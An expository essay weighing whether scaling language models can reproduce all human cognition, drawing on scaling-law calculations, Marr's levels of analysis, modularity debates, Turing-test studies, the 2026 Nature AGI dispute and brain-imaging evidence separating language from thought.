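# Can scaling language models reproduce all of human cognition?

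## What it means to expand a language model and to reproduce a cognitive function

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks, which produce prose that readers struggle to tell from a person's. Some AI researchers expect that larger models, given more data and computing power, will eventually show every ability of the human mind, including memory, perception, planning and understanding other people. Many cognitive scientists and neuroscientists doubt this. They see language as one ability among many, so a system could talk like a person without having a person's other abilities.

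In daily life, people tend to assume that whoever uses language well can also think. When somebody says "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", the listener infers that the speaker knows a rule and can apply it, and is nearly always right. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference is unreliable for machines. They describe two fallacies: that whatever is good at language must be good at thought, and that whatever is bad at thought must be a bad model of language. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, one of their co-authors, put the sceptical view more bluntly to the journalist George Musser: "They're language processors" (Musser, 2024, *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*). But Mahowald and colleagues also grant that people put much of what they know into words, so a network trained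 on text learns much that is not about language. Fluency alone is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can think.

Both camps also use "expand", "reproduce" and "module" in more than one sense, and part of their disagreement disappears once the senses are apart.

### How a language model works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the fragments need not mean anything. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that loosely encodes what the token might mean. A stack of layers then revises every vector using the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the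 sports equipment, but if "baseball" came earlier in the text, the animal features may drop out. Engineers call the step that uses earlier tokens attention, and they call the design built around it the transformer.

At the end of the stack, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so even a whole essay is produced one token at a time.

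The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, also called weights. These are billions of numbers, most of which set how strongly one unit in the network affects another. During pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. The error is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large errors. Training lowers the average error, which "scaling laws" relate to a model's size and the amount of data used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months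 on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A model that has only learned to predict the next word can continue a text but has had no practice in following instructions. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The rewards and penalties can come from human raters or, for mathematics and code, from automatic checks of the answer. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. So "next-word predictor" is a fair description of how a current model produces its output and of how its training began, but the further training optimises for outputs that earn rewards.

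After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. A conversation affects the model only as text in its input, called the context, and once that text is gone, the network is the same as before. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, notes that many current systems learn only during training or within the context. Developers can train the weights further, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them doing so to keep models up to date, but this happens in the developers' training runs, not during conversations with users.

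### Three ways to expand a model

In the narrowest sense, expanding a language model means scaling it, which is to build a text predictor with more parameters and train it on more text with more computation, while leaving the method much the same. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) credits the breakthroughs behind today's chat programs to this strategy of increasing a generic network's size and training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone.

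A broader sense of "language model" covers the same kind of network trained on more than text. Software can turn images, sound and video into tokens too, as Keller and Eisenmann explain, and a transformer can then process them much as it processes words. The network can also be trained on more kinds of tasks. The result is still called a language model, mostly out of habit. People who disagree about whether language models can see may therefore agree on the facts and mean different things by the term.

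In the broadest sense, expanding a language model means expanding a whole system, of which the network is one part. GPT-5 is a model, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The surrounding software that gives a model tools, stored notes and a way to act is called a harness, or scaffolding. Mahowald and colleagues list calculators, planning programs and separate memory stores among the parts that engineers have attached. Connecting a separately trained vision component would also count as expansion in this sense.

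Whether a language model remembers something can depend on which sense of "language model" a person has in mind. Suppose that a user mentions on Monday that her daughter is allergic to walnuts, and a week later, in a new conversation, asks for a birthday cake recipe. The network on its own has no trace of the allergy, because its weights have not changed since before the first conversation and that conversation is not in the context of the second. But the harness keeps a notes file, to which the model added the line "daughter: walnut allergy" on Monday. When the new request arrives, the harness searches the file and pastes that line into the input, so the model writes a recipe without walnuts.

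Whether a language model remembered the allergy depends on how broadly we define "language model". On the narrowest reading it did not, because a larger text predictor with fixed weights and no file would have failed just as the smaller one would. On the broader reading it partly did, because developers can train a model to write useful notes and look them up at the right moment, and that skill is stored in the weights, though the allergy is not. On the broadest reading the system clearly remembered. Without the file, the answer is no on all three readings.

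Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system. They argue that companies often do not disclose how their products work, that the components may be hard to separate, and that a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product people use. They add that the human brain also has specialised parts, so having them should not disqualify a machine. They acknowledge that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator, and that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can go online. As a minimum safeguard, they propose giving human participants the same tools.

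That makes the comparison fair, but it is still not a comparison of memories. A person who forgot every conversation as soon as it ended but kept a careful diary would pass the walnut test, though her friends would still notice that something was badly wrong. One success with a notes file therefore supports a claim only about that system and that kind of question. Harder tests are needed to show how far notes can substitute for the rest of memory.

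### Matching people and working like people

A cognitive function is a kind of mental work, such as remembering or planning. A machine might reproduce one by doing the work as well as people do, or by doing it in a similar way. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard terms for this difference in his 1982 book *Vision*, which describes three levels at which any information-processing device can be explained. He used a cash register as an example, and the University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explain it at all three levels.

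| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the device do, and why? | It adds, because the total should not depend on the order of the items | It predicts the next token, the objective of pre-training |
| Algorithmic | By what steps, and with what internal code? | It adds the rightmost digits first and carries | Training finds the steps; researchers know only some of them |
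| Implementation | In what physical parts? | Wires and transistors | Artificial units and weights, run on computer chips |

Marr's levels are partly independent. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) explain in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that an adding machine adds whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. The choice of numerals belongs to the algorithmic level. They also insist that the top level, the computational one, covers why a device computes what it does, given the world it operates in. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, uses a narrower definition, equating the computational level with the mapping from inputs to outputs. The narrower definition is enough for a claim about performance, which concerns only whether the outputs are as good as a person's.

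A claim that a machine works as people do is a claim about the algorithmic level. It means that the machine goes through similar steps and represents information in similar ways. Hardly anyone also requires its physical parts to match. Engineers know a language model's training objective and every multiplication that the chips carry out, but they have to discover by experiment how the trained network answers a given question, much as psychologists do with people.

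Test scores alone cannot show whether a model reproduces a cognitive function, because different procedures can give the same right answers. Errors reveal more about which procedure a model uses. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment by McCoy and others in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in text. A person counting item by item would have no reason to do so much worse with 29 than with 30, so GPT-4 was probably not counting that way, even on the lists where it scored well. Later models may well not make this error, but the same reasoning can be applied to other errors.

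Errors can point towards similarity too. People judge an argument valid more readily when they agree with its conclusion, and language models have shown the same bias. GPT-4's probability judgements about related events also failed to add up, with deviations that resembled those of human volunteers. This is suggestive, but I would not lean on it heavily

A network trained on human writing could pick up human mistakes from the text without sharing the process that causes them in people.

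Low scores need the same care. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance on a given occasion, and Ku and colleagues apply this distinction to models. An awkwardly phrased question can hide an ability that another phrasing reveals. A system can also follow a humanlike procedure without getting a humanlike score. For example, a register that carries digits as a schoolchild does will still get sums wrong if it has a faulty key.

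Burnell and colleagues explicitly choose the performance reading. Citing Marr, they judge a system by what it accomplishes and leave aside how. This is sensible for anyone who wants to know which jobs a system can do, but it omits what matters most to a scientist who wants a model of the mind. Even practical users have some reason to care about mechanism, since it helps predict where a system that scores well will suddenly fail, as at 29.

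### Weak and strong senses of "module"

Arguments against scaling often start from the claim that the mind consists of modules. In the weak sense, a module is a specialised part. Barrett and Kurzban (2006) defend this usage in *Modularity in Cognition*, defining modules by functional specialisation, as a biologist might describe the liver or the eye.

The strong sense comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine marks. A Fodor module handles one restricted subject matter, runs automatically, keeps its intermediate steps out of consciousness, works fast (within about half a second) and gives fairly simple outputs. It occupies a fixed place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The most important mark is informational encapsulation,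 which means that while the module is working it can use only its inputs and its own private store of information, and nothing else that the person knows. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows that they are equal.

A system needs most of the nine marks to count as modular, and Fodor thought that perception and language had them but reasoning did not. He argued that a person deciding what to believe may draw on anything she knows, which an encapsulated system by definition cannot do. Peter Carruthers, who holds that the whole mind is modular, drops the requirement of complete encapsulation. The encyclopedia concludes that this does not refute Fodor's argument and shows only that reasoning might be modular in some other sense.

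Barrett and Kurzban complain that critics keep attacking the strong sense of modularity when their opponents mean the weak one. A system can be slow, or open to outside information, and still be specialised. The complaint is fair, but their own definition is too permissive. As they say themselves, every information-processing system in the brain can count as modular under it, and a claim that nothing could refute cannot count against scaling. The claim becomes testable, and so more useful, if the definition also requires separate breakdown, one of Fodor's marks of a module. A module then does one kind of work, and damage to it leaves the rest nearly intact.

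The dispute over whether beliefs can change what a person sees concerns the strong sense, as does Fodor's claim about reasoning. Disputes over language models mostly need only the weak sense, whose test is whether abilities can be damaged separately. Neuroscientists who argue that language is one part of the mind rely on patients who lost their language but kept other abilities, and their argument doesn't require language to be encapsulated. Researchers who look for modules inside a trained network can switch off some of its units and see which abilities suffer. Some AI systems do have an encapsulated part. For example, a calculator attached to a model has access only to the digits the model sends it.

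Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can come to have modules. Engineers can build them in by joining separate components, or they can emerge while a single network trains. Only the first way requires an added part. Evidence that the human mind has modules is therefore not enough to show that a larger network must fall short. One would also have to show that training will not produce the modules on its own.

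## The case that scaling is enough

Researchers who put their hopes in scale expect training to produce whatever the mind has, modules included, without anyone designing the parts. Nobody states the whole argument in one place. Assembled from the people who made it, it runs like this:

1. Text records the products of every kind of human thought, from proofs and plans to apologies and guesses about what somebody else wants.
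2. To predict text ever better, a network has to model whatever produced it, including the world people write about and the minds of the writers.
3. Prediction improves predictably as the network, its training text and its computation grow.
4. So a network with enough of all three will capture the mental functions behind the text.

### Why prediction might require thought

The best-known defender of the idea that prediction requires understanding is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. The day after GPT-4 came out, he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a network learning to predict internet text is learning "a world model", an internal representation of how the world works (transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective announces on the last page that he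 will name the culprit, and the next word is the name. To predict that name reliably, a reader has to work out who did it, because a reader who has picked up only the book's vocabulary and rhythm can do little better than choose a character at random.

Predicting the words in an ordinary sentence also exercises several skills, and no one has to label them. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, calls next-word prediction "extreme multi-task learning" and analyzes a sentence about Joe Biden from Wikipedia. Predicting "Neilia Hunter" after "Biden married" takes knowledge of the world, and predicting the comma after her name takes grammar. The next words, "a student", are almost impossible to guess.

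The machine-learning researcher Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, adds that the training objective rewards a network for keeping all the information that helps prediction, and that nothing can cheat the objective itself. He grants that a network may still get part of the way by memorising and by picking up surface correlations. This is a large concession, because the argument is about perfect prediction and real networks predict imperfectly. Naming the culprit in every crime novel takes understanding, but a network can beat chance just by learning that crime writers often make the least suspected guest the murderer.

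A network that copies people might also get stuck at their level. Sutskever disputes this in a passage reprinted in New Savanna's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever on the mystical powers of artificial neural nets* (2024). He suggests that a good enough network, asked what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, might extrapolate to such a person even if none exists. Beren is more doubtful in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025). Predicting the token after "5 + 4 =" does teach arithmetic, and some enthusiasts hoped that a strong predictor would also complete the line "The solution to alignment is:" with a working method for making AI systems do what people intend. But nobody on the internet has such a method, and a perfect predictor of internet text would continue the line the way people there do.

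This limit hardly matters for reproducing human cognition, which only requires matching people. The bigger problem is that people don't write down everything their minds do. A published proof contains the finished steps but not the week of failed attempts, and hardly anyone writes down how she keeps her balance on a bicycle. A network might reconstruct some of this missing work from the text, but different processes can produce the same text. Even a perfect predictor would therefore match people only in what they write, and it might use a different process to do so.

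### GPT-3 and the Bitter Lesson

None of this shows how close a real network can get. In *The scaling hypothesis*, a long essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2020) drew his evidence from GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, but Gwern reports that it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and solve analogies from a college entrance exam after seeing a few examples in its input. He hypothesizes that networks keep acquiring abilities like these as data and computation grow, because the abilities are the easiest way to improve their predictions when the text is varied enough.

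Gwern called the abstract argument from prediction "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him on its own. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him and concludes that the enthusiasts' usual case depends entirely on one observation, that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. That complaint was fair, but developers have since built many stronger models. They changed the training as well as the size, so the later gains can't be clearly credited to size alone.

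Supporters of scaling also cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton saw that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first, and then a general method with far more computation had overtaken it. In chess, massive search beat programs that encoded human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their ideas about space, objects or other agents and instead build methods that can discover such things.

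If he is right, an engineer who designs memory and planning modules based on psychology textbooks will probably get worse results than someone with a general method and a bigger computer. But the essay supports any general method that improves with computation, and it gives no reason to think that predicting human text is the best one.

Sutton himself doubts that scaling language models is enough. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say rather than what would happen, and that they have no goal in the world to check their answers against. They use enormous computation, as he recommends in "The Bitter Lesson", but they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge, which he warns there against relying on. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the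 bitter lesson.

Sutskever never fully held the conclusion that people draw from his argument. In March 2023 he told Patel that the approach would go "really, really far" but that its exact form was probably not the one that would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind. In November 2025 he told Patel that the models generalise inadequately, which might explain why they do better on tests than in practical use. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides the field's recent history into research from 2012 to 2020, scaling from 2020 to 2025, and research again from 2026. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with $3 billion, so he has a stake in the view that ideas matter more than the size of the budget. However, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions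 it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

### What a scaling law predicts

The claim that prediction improves predictably has the best evidence of the four. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

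L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average prediction error per token, the average of the −ln *p* introduced earlier, measured in nats. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large network trained on infinite text, because writers are not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra error from a finite network, and B/D^b is the extra error from finite text. A and B set how large these extra errors are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

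The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, they give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163
≈ 1.94

An error of 1.94 nats equals the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes about a hundred times the computation, the formula gives an error of 1.81. Returns diminish, but predictably enough that developers can plan for them.

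Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit in 2024. They recovered the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With these constants, the predicted total loss for the same model hardly changes, at 1.97, but the part that scale could still remove falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The total is therefore much better established than the minimum loss, E. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, is right that scaling laws are empirical observations and not properties of the universe.

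There is a larger gap between average error and ability. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in a million, and that lacking it costs 1 nat on that token, which is what happens when the network gives the right answer a probability of 27% instead of 74%. The effect on the average is

1/1,000,000 × 1 nat = 0.000001 nats.

By the published formula, adding about 30 million tokens to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion would lower the error by the same amount. So two models could have the same error to five decimal places while only one has the skill. The skill in Sutskever's example, working out the culprit in a detective novel, would be needed about this rarely. If a novel runs to 100,000 tokens, the culprit's name might be revealed in just one of them. Even if such novels made up a tenth of the training text, which is a generous assumption, those tokens would be one in a million. We therefore can't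 tell from a smooth fall in average error whether a model can solve the crime.

Supporters reasonably reply that rare skills come later. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) supposes that a network acquires separate skills in order of how often they help. If the *k*th most useful skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a), a network with the first *n* skills has a remaining error roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If each skill also takes up a similar amount of the network, this has the same form as the size term in the scaling law. Each skill can arrive abruptly while the average error falls smoothly. Gwern seems to have made the same point in a forum discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, which describes the smooth curve as many separate breakthroughs averaging out.

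On this account, a model could still learn the one-in-a-million skill, because Chinchilla's training text would contain 1.4 million chances to learn it. But a skill ten times rarer would need about ten times as much text to provide as many chances. Michaud and colleagues found their clearest support in artificial tasks whose component skills they knew in advance, and nobody has a list of the skills in ordinary text. The order in which a model learns skills also depends on how often each one helps to predict text, which may have little to do with how much it matters to a person. A model would never learn a function that leaves no trace in the text. Developers can make a model learn a skill sooner by adding examples of it, but then their choice of data deserves some of the credit.

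### The argument from conversation

Many people came to believe in scaling by talking to a chatbot rather than by fitting scaling curves. Their reasoning has a respected precedent in Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing chose conversation because it can touch on almost any subject, so the judge's questions could reveal any ability the machine lacked.

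In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported a test close to Turing's design. Their judges were undergraduates and paid online participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which one they thought was the person.

| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a persona | 73% |
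| Llama 3.1 405B, told to play a persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

Judges had to choose which of two participants was human, and they chose the real person over GPT-4.5 in its persona only 27% of the time. The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5's score halved, although its weights, and therefore its abilities, were the same. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, did about as well as the vastly more capable GPT-4o. Five minutes of chat, much of it small talk, is therefore a better test of whether a system sounds like a stranger online than of how well it thinks. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that Turing replaced the problem of defining intelligence with the problem of fooling an observer, which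 is easy to do.

Turing's test relies on inferring good thought from good language, which Mahowald and colleagues call a fallacy. A language model can master the rules and patterns of a language without being equally good at what people use language for. When a chatbot consoles a user in well-chosen words, the user reads into them the understanding that such words would normally imply.

It is a fallacy to infer from fluency alone that a system thinks well, but a fluent system may still do so. A judge with several hours and some expertise could make the test much harder by asking for a proof or teaching the system a new game. Success would then depend on more than style, so it would be better evidence that the system thinks well.

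### The case that general intelligence has arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, draws on harder tests to argue more ambitiously that current language models already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. They define general intelligence as enough breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that models have reached the lower two tiers, and that it would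 be unfair to demand the third, which few humans reach.

Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. We conclude that other people are intelligent from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, because nothing else explains their behavior so well. Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way. The rival explanation is that a model is a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together pieces of its training text. They reply that models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems, and that training on code improves their reasoning in other fields. Critics keep predicting that models will fail at the next task, and after each success they predict failure at the one after that.

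ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까* cites a March 2025 survey in which most AI researchers did not share Chen and colleagues' confidence: 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to reach human level. The survey is old by the field's standards, and it asked about scaling, whereas the models that Chen and colleagues describe also had extensive further training.

The *Nature* article responds to ten objections, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy website Daily Nous, quotes several of its answers. To the objection that language models have no bodies, the article replies that people would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner objects in the discussion that Hawking had a body and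 acted on his own goals. Conner thinks the serious version of the worry is about feedback, because an intelligent system should be able to act, see what happens and adapt. The alien example answers the claim that intelligence needs limbs, but it doesn't answer this objection about feedback.

The paper sets a low bar for having a world model. A system has one if it can say what would happen if circumstances were different. When asked about dropping a glass and a pillow on a tile floor, current models correctly predict that only the glass will break. This is a fair test of performance, but critics who say that models lack a world model usually mean an internal representation that the system uses to make its predictions. A model could also have learned the correct answer from many sentences about broken glasses.

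Chen and colleagues give a weaker answer to the objection that children learn concepts from few examples while language models need vast amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but learning is itself a cognitive function. A person who needed ten times as many lessons for everything would end up with the same skills but be much worse at learning.

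Critics have objected more to the inference itself than to these answers. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines an enormous look-up table with a good reply to every possible conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that we judge people by their behaviour, but says we do so knowing that they are people. Similarly, a shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but her glance becomes weaker evidence once she learns that someone has filled the shop with convincing fakes.

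Maudlin is right that what we know about a system's origins should affect what we infer from its output. But his table of stored conversations is a weaker objection than he thinks. He says its impossible size doesn't matter, because the table only has to show that good output without intelligence is conceivable. Size does matter when we infer the best explanation, because we have to judge which of the conceivable explanations is likely. A network is far too small to store every conversation, so it must compute its answers in some other way, and the dispute should be about what it computes.

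In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know what produces a language model's behaviour, whereas human minds remain partly unexplained. Engineers built the models to optimise token prediction, and he thinks this mechanism accounts for their behaviour without invoking understanding. But token prediction is the training objective, and it doesn't describe the steps by which the trained network answers a question. Keller and Eisenmann reject this kind of argument for a similar reason, which is that the simplicity of a training objective puts no simple limit on what a network may learn by optimising it.

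Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to infer thought from text that looks thoughtful. Engineers optimise models to produce such text, so its appearance is not independent evidence of thought. This is a strong objection to the argument from conversation, but a weaker one where answers can be checked, because a proof can be tested for correctness however thoughtful it looks.

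*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is the long version of another reply in *Nature*. It describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but people and models reached them differently. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the input flagged the uncertainty. Psychologists who use language models as stand-ins for people risk missing such differences, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that van Rooij and Guest call the systems "decoys" for this reason. Chen and colleagues could accept that models work differently, because they say explicitly that intelligence need not work the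 human way, but the misplaced confidence is harder for them to dismiss, since it is also a failure of performance.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the *Nature* article lowers the standard. They say older definitions of AGI required robust competence in unfamiliar environments, which good scores on known tests do not establish. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts that models improve with scale but argues that available benchmarks leave out part of what general intelligence requires, so rising scores cannot show that a system has general intelligence.

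### "General" does not mean "every"

Some of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In September Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said of the company's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Chen and colleagues do give a definition, but they change it. Daniel Story notes at Daily Nous that they start with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" and later exclude tasks that involve moving a body when they assess language models.

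*Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to the *Nature* article, suggests that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats general intelligence as the ability to reach many goals in many environments, and expects AI to be superhuman at some tasks while making mistakes on others that few people would make. On either view, a system could be generally intelligent and still lack particular human abilities.

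Chen and colleagues agree, writing that general intelligence does not require doing everything. Their conclusion could therefore be true even if scaling cannot reproduce all human cognitive functions. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models, which cannot recall earlier conversations, to neurological patients such as people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He does not think such a deficit stops anyone from being generally intelligent, but someone with Korsakoff's syndrome has still lost a cognitive function.

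## The case that language is only one part of the mind

Korsakoff's syndrome damages memory, but people who have it can usually still hold a conversation. A stroke can take away almost all of a person's language and leave much of their thinking intact. Mahowald and colleagues, including the neuroscientists Kanwisher, Evelina Fedorenko and Anna Ivanova, who study how the brain handles language, base their account of language models on evidence like this. They argue that human thought draws on many specialised systems, that language is one of them, and that a network trained to predict text learns mainly that one. Ivanova summed up the brain evidence in the McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning* (2024): "there is a language processing module and separate modules for reasoning".

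If this argument is right, a larger language model is a better copy of one part of the mind, and the other parts have to come from somewhere else. The claim about brains is well supported, with some gaps, but the claim about what a network can learn from text needs separate evidence.

### Two kinds of competence

Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. A speaker of standard English says "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", with a plural verb to match "dogs", although the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. Functional competence is using language to get things done in the world. A man who gasps "Water!" in the desert wants a drink, but a hiker who says it may be warning a friend about a hidden stream. The listener cannot use grammar to tell these meanings apart, because both speakers say the same word.

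It takes formal competence to recognise that "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" is good English, and functional competence to conclude, after hearing that the syntax has improved, that the semantics has too. Mahowald and colleagues report that some earlier models were sensitive to the form of such sentences but had trouble with the inference.

They list four capacities that people need for using language but that are not themselves linguistic:

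| Capacity | What it covers | Evidence that it is separate from language in people |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | Logic, mathematics, programming, unfamiliar problems | A different brain network responds to these tasks |
| World knowledge | Facts and common sense | People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, lose it but can still speak |
| Situation tracking | Who and what is where as a story or conversation goes on | A different network follows stories, with or without words |
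| Social cognition | What other people believe, want and mean | A different network responds when people work out someone's thoughts |

Formal and functional competence are not clearly separate in the case of meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count word meanings as part of formal competence, and general knowledge about things as part of functional competence. Knowing what "pumpkin" means would then be formal, and knowing that pumpkins are usually orange would be functional, but it is hard to say where the word's meaning ends and knowledge about pumpkins begins.

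Networks pick up formal competence early, at a fairly small size and from fairly little text. According to Mahowald and colleagues, it appeared in models about the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and then levelled off near the maximum. One small model trained on no more words than a ten-year-old might have heard scored 86% on a test of distinguishing grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, compared with 89% for people. Functional competence improved less steadily as models grew, and developers turned to further training and additional software to improve it.

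Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, doubt that language models have mastered even the formal side of language. They show ChatGPT missing an agreement error and defending its judgement with an explanation that no speaker would give. They argue that people who know a rule consistently spot violations of it, so a system that applies the rule only sometimes may never have learned it. But their demonstrations are a few exchanges with ChatGPT in early 2023, and Mahowald and colleagues rightly warn against drawing conclusions from single examples, whether they show a model succeeding or failing.

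### Finding the language network

The claim about brains rests partly on scans. The exact location of the language network varies from person to person, so researchers first find it in each volunteer with a short task called a localiser. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) describes one. The volunteer lies in a scanner that measures blood oxygen, which rises where the brain is working harder. In some blocks she reads twelve-word sentences, and in others she reads strings of twelve pronounceable nonwords, such as "bizby" and "acworrily". Both are shown at 0.45 seconds per word. She presses a button after each sentence or string to keep her awake.

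Both conditions require her to look at letters, sound them out and press the button. Comparing the two cancels most of the brain activity these tasks produce and leaves mainly the activity related to word meanings and grammar. The researchers then take six regions where language areas usually lie, three in the left frontal lobe and three further back. In each, they keep the tenth of her brain tissue with the clearest extra response to sentences. These patches are her language network for the rest of the experiment. Brain areas sit in slightly different places in different people, so averaging many people's scans can make two neighbouring areas with different jobs look like one. Finding the patches separately in each person avoids this common error.

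Once the researchers have located the network, they can give the volunteer any other task and see whether the same areas respond. According to Mahowald and colleagues, these areas respond when people listen to, read or produce sentences. They do not respond to arithmetic, logic problems, computer code, music, facial expressions, gestures, or thinking about what somebody else believes.

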